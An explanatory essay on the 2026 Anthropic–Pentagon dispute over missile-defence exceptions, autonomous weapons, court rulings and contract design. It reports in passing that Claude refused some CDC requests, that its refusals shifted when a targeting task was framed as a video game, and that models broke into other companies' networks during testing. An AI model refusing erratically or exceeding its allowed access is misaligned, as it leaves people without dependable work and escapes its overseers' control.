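American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the terms. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The policy permitted offensive cyber operations, so Anthropic did not need to make an exception for cyber defence.

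Missile defence was less clear. An interceptor that fires by itself is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, but it is arguably not lethal if it hits an uncrewed missile. An explicit exception would have removed the doubt.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing wider use of Claude, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

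### The missile question

During the talks, Michael asked what would happen if missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help stop them. According to people familiar with the administration's view, Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack (Albergotti, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, 2026). A defence official gave a similar account in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's spokesman called the story "patently false" and said every draft of the contract would have allowed "missile defense and similar uses".

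| Account | When | The threat | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the administration | Early December | Hypersonic missiles | Contact us during the attack |
| Defence official | January | One intercontinental missile | Call us and we would work it out |
| Michael's sworn declaration | 4 December | Not specified | The Pentagon would have to call "in real time" for an exception |
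| Anthropic | Throughout the talks | Missiles in general | The contract would allow it in advance |

Michael later supported part of Anthropic's account. In a March podcast reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said the company had offered one exception for a Chinese hypersonic missile and another for a drone swarm. He and Anthropic still disagree about whether the company ever expected a telephone call before the military used an exception. Amodei may have answered carelessly in December and the company may have written something clearer afterwards, though its spokesman's phrase "every iteration" is hard to reconcile with that.

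Michael linked the dispute to Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield. In his example, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese missile, and a human operator may not be able to tell what to shoot at. He thought automatic fire would carry little risk in that case "because it's in space". He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep. He said the Pentagon was developing procedures that would allow more or less autonomy depending on the risk.

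Both are examples of narrow autonomous defence, yet Michael used them to argue for removing the limits altogether. "Exceptions doesn't work," he said, because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. This is some of the best evidence in these cases that officials use narrow defence to justify a wider permission. But it does not show that missile defence led the Pentagon to demand "all lawful use". Michael said the Pentagon began insisting on this after discussing exceptions, whereas according to the court it made the demand at the start of the talks. He may have chosen the missile example to defend a position the Pentagon already held.

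### The break, and two courts

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a danger to national security (a "supply chain risk"), which would cut it off from defence work, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

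Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced the designation, which the government had never before used against an American company, according to The Decoder.

The difficulty of defining an exception probably did not cause the break by itself, because the two sides had apparently almost settled the wording on weapons. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". The one change he still required concerned surveillance.

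Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Claude might refuse a task |

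Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute the California court's finding on motive but read the other law differently. The appeals court's majority wrote that a supply chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

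On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, since the court has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

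Neither case will settle whether an exception for missile defence is a good idea. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose other suppliers, and the Pentagon has been doing so. In September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

While its lawyers argued that Anthropic could not be trusted, the government in effect made its own partial exception for cyber defence. In March some officials privately wanted the company's models for this work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model particularly good at finding and fixing software flaws, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment".

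### Other companies' terms

OpenAI and xAI accepted use for all lawful purposes before the deadline, according to Fortune (2026), and Michael said Google had too. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with other AI companies but not with Anthropic, DW reported.

Yet OpenAI also has a limit on weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's July principles, its Pentagon contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Read literally, this is stricter than Anthropic's offer, because it has no stated exception for missile defence. Its practical effect depends largely on what "direct" means and how the limit fits with "all lawful purposes". Amodei, who is not a neutral judge of a rival, told his staff in February that OpenAI's safeguards were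 "safety theater". But if the Pentagon could accept this restriction from OpenAI, it could probably have accepted something similar from Anthropic.

Anthropic's general rules have since become harder to reconcile with its offer. Rules it announced on 8 October bar customers from using Claude to build software for targeting, fire control or engagement, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Since every missile defence needs fire-control software, even a programmer improving Phalanx would seem to be breaking these rules unless a government contract set different terms, as the earlier one did. On 20 November Michael complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His complaint goes well beyond the two restrictions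 in dispute in February.

### The company's argument

Amodei does not oppose autonomous weapons on principle. He told WBUR (2026) that today's AI systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and have a basic unpredictability that nobody has solved.

A test published in November, in which his own product did badly, supports him. Vals AI, an evaluation company, showed leading models computer-generated battlefields and real satellite photographs and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and 14 civilians as targets in a single scene. In photographs of Minab, in Iran, it marked a primary school beside a military compound in 69 per cent of responses. American missiles had reportedly hit that school in February, killing more than 150 people.

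OpenAI's three models never marked the school, so not all current models make this error. The test was also simpler than real targeting, where a military would normally add more intelligence and checks. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that researchers sometimes asked for exactly three targets, which may encourage a model to guess. Still, a model that marks a school this often should not choose targets alone.

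On this view, missile defence can be treated as a separate case because path and speed identify a missile far better than a photograph identifies a building. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, said in March that American forces had used autonomous weapon systems for more than 40 years, according to Yudilevich. Yudilevich adds that these systems use older, thoroughly tested technology. That record supports automatic interception, but it is not evidence that a language model would do it well.

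### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's case starts from accountability. Congress and the president make the rules for war, and officers who break them can be punished, while a company's executives answer to its owners. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

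The Pentagon also says existing rules are enough. It told The Washington Post that humans would remain in the loop for every decision to use nuclear weapons. Its spokesman said in February that it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons and wanted only the freedom to use AI lawfully. However, according to Pirate Wires, Michael has said the Pentagon does want the capability. "Lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because no American law bans autonomous weapons as a class and the administration can rewrite Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on them, by itself.

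Michael's objection to exceptions is harder to answer. A list written in 2026 will omit some emergency in 2036, and an officer may lose time wondering whether a use is on the list. *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes an email in which Michael rejected Anthropic's whole approach: "There is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". He has a point, since a Patriot battery can protect a city or an advancing army. But a contract can refer to a weapon's target without classifying the weapon as defensive or offensive.

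The facts give less support to the fear of a veto. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it cannot monitor, change or disable Claude once the military has installed it on a classified network. Sarah Heck, its head of policy, swore that the company had offered contract language disclaiming any right to veto lawful operations. An officer with 90 seconds left could use Claude without calling anyone, and the worst consequence would be a contract dispute afterwards.

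Even with a contract exception, the model might refuse. The appeals court gave weight to an incident in which Claude refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the commercial version. Refusals can also be erratic. In the Vals test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked targets in 36 per cent of responses to a plain request, but in 82 per cent when researchers said it was a video game. Such inconsistent refusals are a poor safeguard against misuse, and an officer could not rely on the model in an emergency. Testing the military version before using it would help more than deleting a contract clause, which does not retrain the model.

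### What a language model could do in missile defence

In the hypothetical question, Claude could help to shoot down a missile, but in practice fire-control software like that of Phalanx and Aegis already does most of that job. The software repeats its calculations many times a second, and engineers can test them against known physics.

A language model is badly suited to shooting down missiles at close range because it responds too slowly. If it writes 100 tokens (fragments of words) per second, a 200-token answer takes two seconds. In that time, a missile flying at 900 metres per second travels 1.8 km, which is further than the effective range of a Phalanx gun.

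A language model could be useful before the attack, or at a level where people have more time:

- Engineers could use it to write and test fire-control code.
- A ship's officers could ask it to find contradictions in the rules they have drafted for Aegis.
- Analysts could have it compare intelligence reports and warn of a likely launch.
- A commander could get a short explanation of conflicting sensor data, if there were a minute or two to read it.

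The model would not fire a weapon in any of these cases, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover them, though Anthropic's October rules might restrict at least the first. The last two could still influence the decision to fire, and a persuasive but wrong summary could mislead a commander much as Patriot's display misled its crew.

An AI agent could also supervise the conventional software, for example by deciding when to switch it to automatic. This would delegate much more to the AI than helping with code does, and an exception for "missile defense" might permit such use without anyone having considered it.

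### Three borderline uses

A contract could define the exception by purpose, as in Anthropic's public phrase "missile defense and similar uses", or by target, for example by letting software engage only uncrewed weapons already in flight towards whatever it is defending.

| Use | Exception by purpose | Exception by object |
|---|---|---|
| Drone swarm with crewed aircraft among it | Probably covers the swarm, and perhaps the aircraft | Covers the drones, but a person must approve any shot at an aircraft |
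| Launcher about to fire | Arguable | Does not cover it |
| Server running a cyber attack | Arguable | Does not cover it, so cyber defence needs its own rule |

#### The swarm

Suppose radar detects 100 objects, and the software identifies 90 as drones with high confidence. It could engage those and refer the other ten to an operator. If each took ten seconds to review, the operator would need 100 seconds, and a jet-powered drone flying at 550 km/h covers about 15 km in that time. Two operators would need half as long. The rule is workable if the radar gives enough warning, and it still lets the military shoot down an enemy bomber after someone approves.

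But the software can still make mistakes, however the exception is worded. If two friendly aircraft are in the swarm in each raid and the software has a 1 per cent chance of confidently mistaking each for a drone, about one raid in 50 will produce such a mistake. Over 50 raids, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. The exception would therefore need a definition, a tested error rate and a rule for keeping friendly aircraft out of the area.

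#### The launcher

Destroying a launcher can be the surest way to stop a missile, so a contract exception defined by its purpose could easily grow to include such strikes. The software would then have to predict what the launcher's crew intended, and the strike would probably kill them. If the two countries were not already at war, the strike could also start a war.

An exception by object allows automatic fire only at a missile in the air, never at its launcher. Claude could still help to find the launcher, and an officer could order the strike. The military would lose only the permission to strike the launcher without that order. This is a real drawback, because the officer would sometimes be too late to prevent the launch, but defences might still stop the missile.

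#### The server

Wording written for missiles is little help with cyber defence, because there is no munition and the attack may pass through an innocent party's computer. The January 2026 terms also help little, because they allowed offensive cyber operations and banned only *lethal* autonomous warfare. An agent that disabled a foreign server without approval might have broken no restriction, unless the shutdown endangered lives, for example because a hospital depended on the server. Anthropic's contract was stricter about weapons that might kill people than about automated hack-back, which could still cause an international crisis.

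The edge of the defended network would be a better boundary. Software could block traffic, isolate computers and repair flaws inside it by itself, but a person would have to approve anything done to a computer outside it. If the attacker had rented a server from an American company, the military could ask that company to switch it off.

This boundary would also need technical barriers. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that models broke into other companies' networks during testing. A contract clause will not contain an agent that can do this by accident and has no part in enforcing the clause.

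### Making an exception hold

An exception by object does reasonably well in all three cases, provided that cyber defence has a separate rule. The exception would still be hard to enforce, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and would have had to rely on the Pentagon to report its own violations. Giving the company live access would solve that problem but create the outside control that the Pentagon feared. An inspector general or a congressional committee could examine the logs instead.

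The contract could also provide for unforeseen emergencies. It might let a senior commander exceed the exception for a few days without asking the supplier, but require the commander to explain the decision to Congress afterwards, as the defence secretary must after waiving the senior review of a weapon. This would answer much of Michael's objection, although the override could become routine if Congress never challenged it.

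Even a well-written contract would bind only one supplier, and the Pentagon replaced Claude within months. Lawfare, a legal publication that Albergotti cites, argued that Congress should set these terms instead of leaving them to a defence secretary and a chief executive. A law would apply to every supplier, so the next company to want the contract could not offer to drop those terms.
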